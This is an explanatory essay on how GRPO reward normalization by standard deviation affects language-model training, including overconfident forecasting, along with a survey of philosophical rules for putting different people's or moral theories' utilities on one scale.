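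Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, provide indirect support from training models on multi-turn tasks. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the part of the update from the task grew with the variance, while the part from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. They conclude that updates on low-variance prompts carry little information about the task, and they train only on the prompts with the highest variance. Their derivation uses advantages that are not divided by the rewards' spread. Dividing would enlarge the task's part of the update on low-variance prompts, but it would enlarge both signal and noise.

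Random noise can do little damage. Hou flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts while training with the standard division, and two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate checker produced. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of groups because they push the model in different directions on different samples. Errors that always favour the same feature add up. When Hou rewarded only the correct answer format, the runs kept 30% and 16% of the improvement. If a reward model scores longer greetings slightly higher, division will amplify that bias on every prompt where nothing else separates the responses.

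Advantages with the same standard deviation can still differ in other ways. For a prompt with success rate p, the standardized advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At 48% these are 1.04 and −0.96, and at 16% they are 2.29 and −0.44. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the first batch of a run that mixed subjects. Physics questions, with 48% accuracy, had nearly symmetric advantages, while instruction-following prompts, with 16% accuracy, had many small negative ones and a few very large positive ones. So if the checker wrongly accepts a single response to a hard prompt, that response can have a large effect.

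### Forecasts that become too confident

On a maths problem, dividing rewards by their spread can slow or speed up learning, but a model that always gives the right answer is still best. Forecasting is different because the same evidence can precede different outcomes.

Suppose that for each of ten events the evidence supports a probability of 70%, and seven of them happen. The model makes several forecasts for each event, all close to 70%. The Brier score penalizes a forecast p by 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and by 2p² if it doesn't. Near 70%, raising the forecast slightly reduces the first penalty at a rate of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and increases the second at a rate of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Over the ten events,

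upward pull: 7 × 1.2 = 8.4
downward pull: 3 × 2.8 = 8.4

and the model stays at 70%, as it should. But scores within a group also spread out in proportion to those rates, so they vary more on the three surprises. Dividing each group by its standard deviation removes the 1.2 and the 2.8 and leaves seven equal pulls upward against three downward. The ratio stays at seven to three however high the forecasts climb, so the model drifts towards certainty.

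Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version. In large groups, the divided update pushes the model's forecasts toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k), ignoring a small constant added to σ(k) for numerical stability. Here q(k) is the correct probability of outcome k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's forecasts would earn under that outcome. With more than two outcomes, the resulting forecast may be too flat, or may shift probability from some outcomes to others, instead of being too confident.

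They also tested it on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, which they trained to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. One pair of runs used a logarithmic score as the reward and differed only in whether rewards were divided by their spread. After 39 steps, the average Brier penalty over 3,188 forecasts was 0.779 with division and 0.687 without. The average log score, where higher is better, was −2.127 with division and −1.542 without. The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly. Division mostly harmed calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The forecasts were too confident, as the ten-event example would lead us to expect.

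A second pair of runs, with the Brier score as the reward, showed a similar gap (0.763 against 0.673). That gap overstates the effect, because 121 forecasts from the run with division were invalid and received the worst possible score, against 3 from the other run. On the forecasts that were valid in both runs, the model trained with division was still significantly worse. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division for a smaller model raised a measure of how faithfully it expresses its own uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

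The division can also change where training ends up when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a diversity bonus under which two answers should both keep some probability. In the paper's calculations, the division shifts those probabilities by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

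### What developers use

Published methods differ. *Magistral* subtracts each group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch, and Khatri and colleagues also normalized over the batch. Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues removed the division. Cheng and colleagues kept per-prompt division for a mixture of subjects and added a correction that shrinks some advantages according to how varied the model's responses are. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* uses one running average for all questions.

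The type of reward explains part of this variety. With a reliable checker and groups of eight, a developer risks little by dividing and may gain some speed. With a noisy reward model, or a reward meant to elicit honest probabilities, leaving the division out has worked better in experiments so far.

### What counts as an important prompt

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a dosage question once in a hundred attempts, and a dull reply to a greeting equally often. If a checker awards 0 for these responses and 1 for the rest, both prompts have the same standard deviation and GRPO gives them the same weight. Scoring the dangerous answer −100 instead of 0 to reflect its severity would not change this, because standardized advantages for a two-valued reward depend only on how often the better and worse responses occur.

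Skipping the division would preserve the −100, but the update would then depend on whatever scale the rewards have, and a reward model's scale may reflect how it was trained more than how much is at stake in the answer. A developer who trusts neither the raw scale nor the divided one can set the weights deliberately, by including more dosage prompts or by multiplying their advantages after the division.

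The weight GRPO gives a prompt also changes as the model learns. When the success rate on the dosage question rises from 50% to 99%, the weight on a further small improvement rises from 2 to 10 in large groups, although a wrong answer is as dangerous to a patient as before. The weight depends on how much the rewards for the current model's responses vary, regardless of the stakes of the question.

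## How have philosophers proposed to put utilities on one scale?

Philosophers and economists have considered six divisors for comparing utilities between people or moral theories, including the standard deviation, which GRPO also uses. The rules differ only in how they measure the spread of a person's or theory's utilities across a set of options.

### Six ways to measure spread

Write u(x) for a scorer's number for option x, and n for the number of options.

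| Rule | Divide the scores by |
|---|---|
| Range | highest score − lowest score |
| Mean-to-minimum | mean score − lowest score |
| Maximum-to-mean | highest score − mean score |
| Variance | √(Σ (u(x) − mean)² / n), the standard deviation |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Σ ∣u(x) − median∣ / n |
| Mean absolute difference | average of ∣u(x) − u(y)∣ over all pairs of options |

Economists call the range rule the zero-one rule, because it can put everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000 as the "principle of equity among moral theories". In any situation, the principle treats each theory's most right action as equally right, and each theory's least right action as equally right. Daniel Hausman had argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare strengths of preference between people.

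The next two rules began as objections to the first, meant to show that the choice of rule is arbitrary. In 1970 Amartya Sen doubted that the zero-one rule was uniquely fair, since one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities sum to 1. When the worst option is at 0, the sum is the number of options times the distance from the minimum to the mean, so Sen's alternative is the mean-to-minimum rule as long as everyone scores the same number of options. Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart had not equalized the mean and the maximum instead.

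*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* adds the last three rules and argues that the choice among rules is not arbitrary. If a scorer rates all options equally, every divisor is zero. The scores are then left unchanged, because an indifferent scorer cannot affect which option is chosen.

The rules can give different results. For example, suppose Alice and Bob score five responses. Alice cares about only one feature, which only responses A and B have, while Bob strongly prefers one response to the other four.

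| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Only A and C can win, because Alice rates A and B equally and Bob prefers A to B, while both rate C at least as high as D and E.

| Rule | Alice's divisor | Bob's divisor | Total for A | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
| Mean-to-minimum | 4 | 3 | 3.17 | 3.33 | C |
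| Maximum-to-mean | 6 | 7 | 1.95 | 1.43 | A |
| Variance | 4.90 | 3.58 | 2.60 | 2.80 | C |
| Deviation from the median | 4 | 2.2 | 3.41 | 4.55 | C |
| Mean absolute difference | 6 | 4.2 | 2.14 | 2.38 | C |

A smaller divisor gives a scorer more weight, and C wins whenever Bob's divisor is less than 0.8 times Alice's. The rules can disagree only because Alice's and Bob's scores have different shapes. If Bob had used Alice's numbers in a different order, each of the six rules would have given both the same divisor. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, calls such exactly symmetric cases the easy ones.

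### Theories with awkward shapes

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the rules by a principle of *equal say*, which holds that theories to which a person gives equal credence should have equal influence on that person's decisions. The aim is to avoid favouring one theory from the start. They first apply the principle to theories whose scores have extreme shapes.

A *top-heavy* theory rates most options near the top and a few as terrible. Turning it upside down gives a *bottom-heavy* theory. Suppose a top-heavy theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0. Its mean is 9, so the distance from its maximum to its mean is 1. For the upside-down version, that distance is 9. The maximum-to-mean rule therefore gives the top-heavy theory nine times the weight of the bottom-heavy one, and the mean-to-minimum rule does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules because they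 think turning a theory upside down should not change its influence.

Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, gives a reason to doubt that premise and treat good and bad extremes differently. A random policy would achieve the mean and the best policy would achieve the maximum, so the difference between them is the improvement an agent is meant to make. It is less clear why the worst possible outcome should affect a theory's weight, and Armstrong suspects that counting it invites extortion.

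The case against the range rule compares theories with two other shapes. A *bipolar* theory sorts options into two clusters. One example is a view on which violating rights is forbidden, everything else is permitted, and nothing else makes much difference. An *outlier* theory rates nearly all options about the same, with a few far above or below. Suppose each theory scores 100 options from 0 to 1. The bipolar theory puts half at 0 and half at 1, and the outlier theory puts one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. If two options are picked at random, their bipolar scores differ by 1 about half the time, while their outlier scores are equal 96% of the time. The range rule doesn't change these scores, so the combined ranking depends almost entirely on the bipolar theory. The variance rule doubles the bipolar theory's scores and multiplies the outlier theory's by about 14.

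The problem becomes vivid in the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with bounded value. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Count each happy life as 1 and each life of agony as −1, and suppose the lie saves four lives. Under the range rule,

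cost of lying: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
benefit of lying: 0.99 × 4 / 20,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000002

so Sophie should tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find it incredible that she should do so even with only 0.000001% credence in absolutism, as the range rule implies.

The variance rule may not help Sophie, though. No matter how many actions absolutism forbids, the gap between a forbidden and a permitted action is at least two of its standard deviations, so lying loses at least 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the standard deviation of value on the utilitarian theory is s lives, lying gains 0.99 × 4/s, which exceeds 0.02 only if s is below 198. Giving the ten-billion-life extremes a combined weight of four in ten quadrillion among the options makes s about 200. Sophie's case shows how much power the range rule gives bipolar theories, but whether the variance rule does better depends on how much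 weight remote possibilities receive.

### Say as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord support their conclusion with formal arguments as well as cases. The first argument starts from a theory that is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on any choice. They propose to measure a theory's influence by how far its scores lie from those of the nearest indifferent theory.

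With n options, a theory's scores are a point in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form the line on which all coordinates are equal. The squared Euclidean distance from a theory to the indifferent theory that gives every option the score a is

Σ (u(x) − a)²

This is smallest when a is the mean, so the shortest distance is √(Σ (u(x) − mean)²), which is √n times the standard deviation. Since √n is the same for all theories scoring the same options, giving them equal distances means giving them equal variances.

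Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. The nearest indifferent score is the median if distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and the midpoint between the best and worst scores if distance is the largest difference.

| Distance | Nearest indifferent score | Alice's distance | Bob's distance | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Mean | 10.95 | 8 | Variance |
| Sum of absolute differences | Median | 20 | 11 | Deviation from the median |
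| Largest single difference | Midpoint of best and worst | 5 | 5 | Range |

The argument for Euclidean distance is that it alone, in a family of such measures, treats all directions in the space equally. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that this does not settle the matter and that someone could prefer another measure as a matter of mathematical taste. Relabelling the options should make no moral difference, and all three distances are unchanged by it. Only Euclidean distance is also unchanged by rotations, which blend the scores of different options. It is hard to see why a fair method of choosing between moral theories would need that property.

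A second weakness is that distance counts every option equally, including those that could never win. Bob's preference for D over E adds to his distance from indifference, even though neither response could win.

### Say as voting power

The second argument does depend on whether a theory could change the outcome. It is based on *voting power*, the chance that one extra vote would decide an election when nothing is known about how the others will vote. Here the extra vote is a tiny increase p in credence in a theory T.

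Let S(x) be the total that option x receives before the change. Afterwards its total is (1 − p)S(x) + pT(x). Suppose T rates A above B. The extra credence makes A overtake B only if B was ahead by less than

p/(1 − p) × (T(A) − T(B))

For small p, the chance that theory T swings the choice between A and B is about p × f × (T(A) − T(B)), where f is the probability density of a tie between A and B. So the chance is proportional to the difference between the utilities T assigns to the two options.

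If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, f is the same for every pair. A theory's voting power, averaged over all pairs, is then proportional to its mean absolute difference. The mean absolute difference rule therefore gives theories equal chances of changing a decision.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think that chances alone leave something out. On a utilitarian view, it matters far more to get one's way about a million deaths than about a pinprick. They therefore multiply the chance of swinging each choice by what the theory gains if it succeeds, which is the same gap again:

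chance × gain ∝ (T(A) − T(B))²

The average squared difference between two options drawn at random is twice the variance. In the example, it is 48 for Alice, whose variance is 24, and 25.6 for Bob, whose variance is 12.8. Equalizing the expected gain from a little extra credence therefore means equalizing variance.

The proof assumes that theories other than T are equally likely to favour any option, and that whether one option is available is independent of which others are. These assumptions may be reasonable before anything is known about the decision, but they no longer hold once someone knows which responses most scorers dislike, as a developer often does. Theories have equal voting power in this sense only on average over imagined decisions, so one theory can still dominate all the real ones.

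Weighting by gains also raises a difficulty that the simpler version avoids. A probability of changing the decision means the same thing for every theory, but a gain has to be measured in some unit, and the proof uses the unit that the normalization itself provides. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord require only that the same scale be used to choose an option and to measure the gain. But treating two theories as gaining equally when their rescaled scores rise equally already assumes an answer to how they compare. On this point, the argument for mean absolute difference has weaker premises.

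They tentatively recommend variance because it is the only rule that can be derived from both arguments, and because they find the versions of the arguments that lead to it the most natural. Preferring variance to its two close relatives is still a matter of judgement, and all three choose C in Alice and Bob's case. Neither argument deals with decisions made in sequence. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization and several other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

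### The economists' case for range

An axiomatic argument from economics for normalizing by range goes back to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 work on combining preferences. One of Arrow's conditions, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow observed that anyone who wants to compare strengths of preference using preferences alone must give up this condition, because the strength of a preference for x over y shows only in how x and y compare with other options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, do give it up. They weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly to let society respond to strength of preference, and apply them to preferences over gambles. They prove that the only rule satisfying these axioms is to rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add the results.

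Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof. They start from a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which society maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities but need not treat people symmetrically. Each person's utilities can be scaled to run from 0 to 1, but at this stage of the proof the weights may depend on everyone's preferences in any way. For example, society could give Alice a high weight because her tastes are unusual, or a low one because they are bad.

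A *separability* axiom requires that Alice's weight relative to Bob's depend only on their two sets of preferences. With three or more people, this makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences, so society can no longer give people extra weight for being in a minority. The last axiom, *anonymity*, requires roughly that swapping two people's preferences swaps their weights.

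Variance normalization satisfies all of this, but it violates *invariance*, the axiom that singles out range normalization. Suppose Alice puts water at 0, tea at 0.7 and coffee at 1, and everyone else is indifferent between the three. Tea is then redundant, because for every person some gamble between coffee and water is exactly as good. If Alice comes to like tea a little less and puts it at 0.5, invariance requires her weight to stay the same. Under the variance rule, the standard deviation of her three scores falls from 0.419 to 0.408, so her preference for coffee over water gains nearly 3% in influence because her opinion of tea changed. Börgers and Choo show that a series of such small changes can turn any preferences in their domain into any others that the same person might have, so if no single change affects the weight, the weight has to be constant.

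Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, says that anonymity introduces comparisons between people because it forbids using different scales for different individuals. Anonymity makes the weights equal, but variance normalization also treats people symmetrically, so anonymity cannot decide between that rule and relative utilitarianism. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses an axiom much like invariance, called independence of redundant acts, to fix the weights when people also disagree about probabilities.

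The best reason to accept invariance is that society can choose gambles as well as single options. Dhillon and Mertens point out that when Alice changes her mind about tea, society can still bring about the same combinations of expected utility. This reasoning also applies to a language model, because its policy is a gamble over responses. Adding a response does not let the policy reach any new combination of expected rewards if every scorer rates it the same as a particular mixture of other responses. The voting-power argument is instead about choosing one option from a list, where a theory can change the outcome between two middling options as well as between extremes. Whether someone accepts invariance may therefore depend on whether they think of the decision as choosing one option or choosing probabilities for all of them.

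Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner's choices might look, without recommending them, and say that the axioms' moral plausibility is irrelevant to the paper. Their proof needs more than six times as many options as people and leaves out some combinations of preferences.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule without comparing different possible sets of preferences. They measure the strength of a preference by a change in probability. If moving from q to p is as good for Alice as a 30-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her preference for p over q has strength 0.3. Their impartiality axiom says that if exactly two people disagree about p and q, with equal strength, society should be indifferent. This gives the range rule's unit a clear meaning but does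 not show that the unit is fair. Karni and Weymark recognize this, calling its use a normative judgement and saying that it treats people as having equal capacities for wellbeing "even if they do not".

### Adding copies, disasters and stars

The range rule is invariant to changes in the middle of the scale but not at its ends. In the earlier example, we could add a response F that Alice scores −5 and Bob scores 0. Neither would choose F, since Alice scores it lowest and Bob scores no response lower. But F increases Alice's range to 15 while Bob's stays at 10, so A's total falls to 0.87, C's remains 1, and C wins.

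A reader discussing Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, which sets out formal tests for such rules, objects that this lets someone rig the result by adding impossible outcomes that are wonderful or terrible according to one theory and neutral according to another. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) avoids part of the problem by measuring the range only over options that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. F then has no effect, but in Alice and Bob's case only A and C remain. They always tie because each scorer's range is now the gap between those two responses.

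Under the rules other than range, listing a response twice can also change which one wins. Suppose a developer lists C, Bob's favourite response, twice, making six responses in all. Under the variance rule, Alice's divisor becomes 4.71 and Bob's 4.18. A's total is now 2.60 and C's is 2.39, so C loses. The extra copy makes C lose under all four rules that had chosen it. Armstrong shows that copies, or *clones*, can change the result of every rule on his list except range. Deviation from the median is not on his list, but this example shows that copies can change its result too.

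Another of Armstrong's tests concerns facts to which no theory assigns value. Suppose an agent will learn whether it is in world X or world Y, each with probability one half, and will then make a yes-or-no choice. One theory assigns value only to the choice in X and the other only to the choice in Y, and each gives its preferred choice a value of 1. The options are plans that say what to do in each world. Each theory gives half the plans an expected value of 0 and the other half 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.25.

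Now suppose the agent will also notice, in Y only, whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. The star's color doesn't matter under either theory. But the agent can now plan to say yes if the star is red and no if it is blue, so under the second theory a quarter of the plans score 0, half score 0.25 and a quarter score 0.5. The theory's standard deviation falls to 0.18, so the variance rule increases its weight by 41%. The rule based on deviation from the median doubles its weight. The range rule and the two one-sided rules are unaffected, because the star does not change the best, worst or average result.

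| Rule | Unaffected by turning a theory upside down | Unaffected by clones | Unaffected by irrelevant facts | Unaffected by adding an unwanted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean-to-minimum, maximum-to-mean | No | No | Yes | No |
| Variance, deviation from the median, mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No | No |

Armstrong concludes that the range rule, which he calls the "dumbest" of the rules, has the best formal properties. But no rule passes the last test, so someone always has to decide which options count. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight options by a prior probability, so two copies of an option could share the original's weight. Their rule would give a stable answer to the clone problem if someone could say what the weights should be.

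In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* Armstrong notes that a "random policy" could mean producing random outputs or choosing at random among outcomes, and that the maximum-to-mean rule depends on which is meant. For a language model, random outputs would be almost entirely gibberish. Peitler and Schlag (2023) use axioms to specify which available options, and which preferences about unavailable ones, may affect society's ranking.

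Choosing a single benchmark avoids having to survey all the options. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested treating an extra dollar as equally valuable under every theory, so that remote possibilities would no longer determine the scale. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have defended a related rule for people, which equalizes the value of a little more income at the poverty line. With this kind of benchmark, the scale depends on how options near the benchmark are valued, and a theory that places almost no value on money would receive an enormous weight.

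## Who or what is owed an equal say?

Giving everyone's utilities the same range or variance can express any of three claims, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The first is the factual claim that people's scales are equal, so that the gap between Alice's best and worst options is as large for her as the gap between Bob's is for him. The second is that, for reasons of fairness or caution, the decision should treat people as if they care equally, even though some may care more than others. The third is that no true comparison exists, so people who want to reach a decision have to adopt some common scale, as voters do when they all score candidates from 0 to 10. Each claim has a counterpart for moral theories.

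What counts as a mistake depends on which of the three claims we accept. In the first section's example, Alice scored responses P and Q at 6 and 2, Bob scored them at 1 and 2, and standardization produced a tie. Suppose we then learned that Alice's preference really is four times as strong as Bob's.

| Reason for equal scales | What counts as an error | After learning about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| The true scales are equal | A rescaled gap that differs from the true gap | Correct the scale, and P wins |
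| Equal treatment is fair or cautious | More influence for one scorer than fairness or caution allows | The tie can stand |
| No true comparison exists | A scale that favours someone arbitrarily or leads to inconsistent choices | The reason no longer applies, because a true comparison exists |

Not knowing how Alice's scale compares with Bob's is different from thinking there is no fact about how they compare. If there is a fact, treating the scales as equal is only a guess, and better evidence should replace it.

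### Fanatical theories and utility monsters

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend equal say as a form of neutrality. If someone is very confident in a moral theory, whichever theory it is, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory.

This requirement is easy to break by accident. Average and total utilitarianism can be put on a common scale by matching them in a world with one person, where the average and the total are the same number. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism then has billions of times as much at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) discusses an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden in which, on this scale, someone should halve average happiness to quadruple a population of 6 billion unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. If the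 two theories are instead matched in worlds of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every real decision.

A theory can also dominate because it treats one kind of act as enormously important. Suppose someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a near-absolutist view, on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The natural way to compare the theories is to assume they agree on the value of a life. Then

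expected cost of a lie = 0.000001 × 10^100 = 10^94 lives

so this person should not lie even to save billions of people. Giving both theories the same variance would greatly reduce the power of the near-absolutist view, but at a price. Saving a life would then count for far less on that view than on utilitarianism, although the two seemed to agree about it.

*Moral Uncertainty* mentions another response, which is to keep the comparison and blame the rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness. This response has some merit, because a one-in-a-million chance that a lie would cause 10^100 deaths would dominate the calculation in the same way, and it would be odd to respond by making each death count for less.

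Robert Nozick's *utility monster* raises the problem for people. If each loaf of bread gives the monster 1,000 units of utility and anyone else 1, maximizing the total means giving the monster all the bread. Someone might think this unfair even if the monster's gains are real, and scale down its utilities for that reason.

### When more really is at stake

The obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so nobody is wronged if Kantianism, a theory built on duties, loses out in a calculation. And if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, its scores should presumably be small. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected on similar grounds to Lockhart's version of the range rule. Lockhart had compared the rule to democratic principles that count votes equally however strongly people feel.

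Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. They agree that it clearly matters if the aim is to avoid fanatical conclusions or to find a workable scale where no true one exists. Equal say is better understood as protection for the person deciding than as something owed to theories. Without it, that person would act entirely on a theory that is almost certainly false.

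People can be wronged, but they do not always have the same amount at stake. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes Donald, who gives $5 to a charity so that a child gets a mosquito net. He donates because he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. If we scaled both people's utilities to the same range over just the two outcomes of donating and not donating, his loss would exactly cancel the child's gain. The same rule that keeps a utility monster from outweighing everyone else would here give too little weight to a child at risk of malaria.

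### Hausman's argument from preferences alone

Daniel Hausman argued for equal scales without appealing to fairness. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) argues against the view that people's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied. Taken literally, that view makes utility only a position in a person's ranking of possible states of the world.

If we know only the order of each person's ranking, we can compare just three positions between people: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Counting the alternatives above and below an option doesn't help, because their number depends on how finely we divide them. We can work out the distances between options in a person's ranking from their preferences among gambles. If each person's resulting scale has a top and a bottom, Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the only way left to compare preferences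 between people.

The crucial step is that everyone at the bottom of their ranking must be equally badly off. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of theirs. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so on this view nothing could make Jill's position lower than Ira's. Anyone who thinks it is lower must be considering something other than preference satisfaction, such as how much pain she feels.

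Hausman also asks what would happen if Jill's preferences changed to match Ira's while she stayed at the bottom. If she had been worse off than Ira, the change would make her better off, because she would now be in the same position as Ira. But it would also leave her no better off, because none of her preferences would be satisfied, just as before. Avoiding this contradiction requires accepting that Ira and Jill were equally badly off all along. The same reasoning applies when both are at the top.

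The ranking in this argument covers everything a person has ever conceived of. Hausman distinguishes his rule from one that assigns 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best option available in a particular decision. So his argument doesn't support equalizing ranges over the eight responses a model happened to write for one prompt.

Hausman also didn't recommend the zero-one rule. Suppose Ira and Jill live in identical cottages. Ira can't imagine anything better. Jill can imagine a palace, and she thinks the cottage is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the palace and a 50% chance of the worst life she can imagine. The rule gives Ira a welfare of 1 and Jill a welfare of 0.5, only because she has more imagination. Hausman accepts that his rule has this kind of consequence and takes it as a reason to reject the preference view, because morality requires comparisons between people and the only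 comparison the view permits is implausible.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, agrees that the zero-one rule follows if we may use only choices, but denies that choices are enough. Two people, Mack and Jenny, could make the same choice between every pair of options even though Mack is persistently happier. This supports Hausman's conclusion about welfare.

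Greaves and Lederman suggest that the preference view might do without the zero-one rule if strength of preference is a basic fact about people and does not depend on positions in a ranking. We say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such remarks are literally true, the distance from worst to best can be greater for Jill than for Ira. They add that this idea needs much more work. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also looks for a solution in the difference between preferring one thing to another and desiring something. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She adds that if a theory of welfare had to yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too.

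Even if Hausman's argument works, it is an awkward basis for normalization, because anyone who uses it to justify equal ranges must also accept the view of welfare that Hausman thought it refuted.

### Imagining life as someone else

John Harsanyi, whose theorem is the standard argument for adding utilities, tried to base comparisons between people on the content of their lives. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have *extended preferences*, which include preferences about being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. A single ranking of extended preferences covers both people's lives. If Makena's choices among gambles give the four combinations of person and dish the values below, then by her standard Laurence gains half as much from his favourite dish as she does from hers.

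| | Eats meat | Eats fish | Gain from favourite dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Makena | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Being Laurence | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Using Laurence's extended preferences might give a different answer. Harsanyi believed that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, traces this belief to a confusion between what causes a preference and what the preference is about. Even if the description of a life includes everything that shaped the tastes of the person living it, people will still judge that life by their own values. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, can each know all about the other's life and still prefer their own.

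Greaves and Lederman argue that there is no attractive way to handle such disagreements. If we combine everyone's extended preferences, the result can overrule what Makena wants for her own life. If we call one life better than another only when no rational, informed person prefers the other, we can make hardly any comparisons between people, since in a whole country someone will nearly always disagree. If we say that fully rational people always prefer the life that is in fact better, the account becomes circular, because it also explains which life is better by what those people prefer. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), they add that combining these preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, and they recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid it.

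Sevilla describes an alternative from Broome that compares people without using preferences. If certain features determine how good a life is, two people whose lives share those features are equally well off. One such match gives their scales a common point, and a second match at a different level of well-being fixes the unit. But someone has to say which features make a life good, and the preference view was meant to leave that to each person.

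### Theories with common ground

Some moral theories are easier to compare. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, imagines Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. On one of her two theories only pleasure counts. On the other, beauty counts too, and one unit of beauty is defined as the amount worth one unit of pleasure. If p is her credence in the pleasure-only theory,

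expected value = pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

With p at 0.8, ten units of beauty are worth two units of pleasure. This comparison depends on what the theories have in common and doesn't require measuring the spread of their scores. A theory that values two things can also make it possible to compare theories that each value only one of them. For instance, Clara could compare a pleasure-only theory with a knowledge-only theory if she also had some credence in one that values both.

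An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows that equalizing the spread discards this information. Two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only one gives weight to other animals, counting each as half a human. The last column shows the theory that includes animals rescaled to the range of the humans-only theory.

| World | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
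| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

After rescaling, the theory that includes animals gives humans a fifth as much value as the other theory does. Under the variance rule, the figure is 22%. If this were right, someone who came to care about animals would have to care much less about people than before.

In the book's contrasting example, Meursault first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that even his own happiness does. It seems natural to say that less and less is at stake for him. But if all theories must have equal spread, each loss makes the remaining values more important, until he loses the last one and the stakes suddenly drop to zero.

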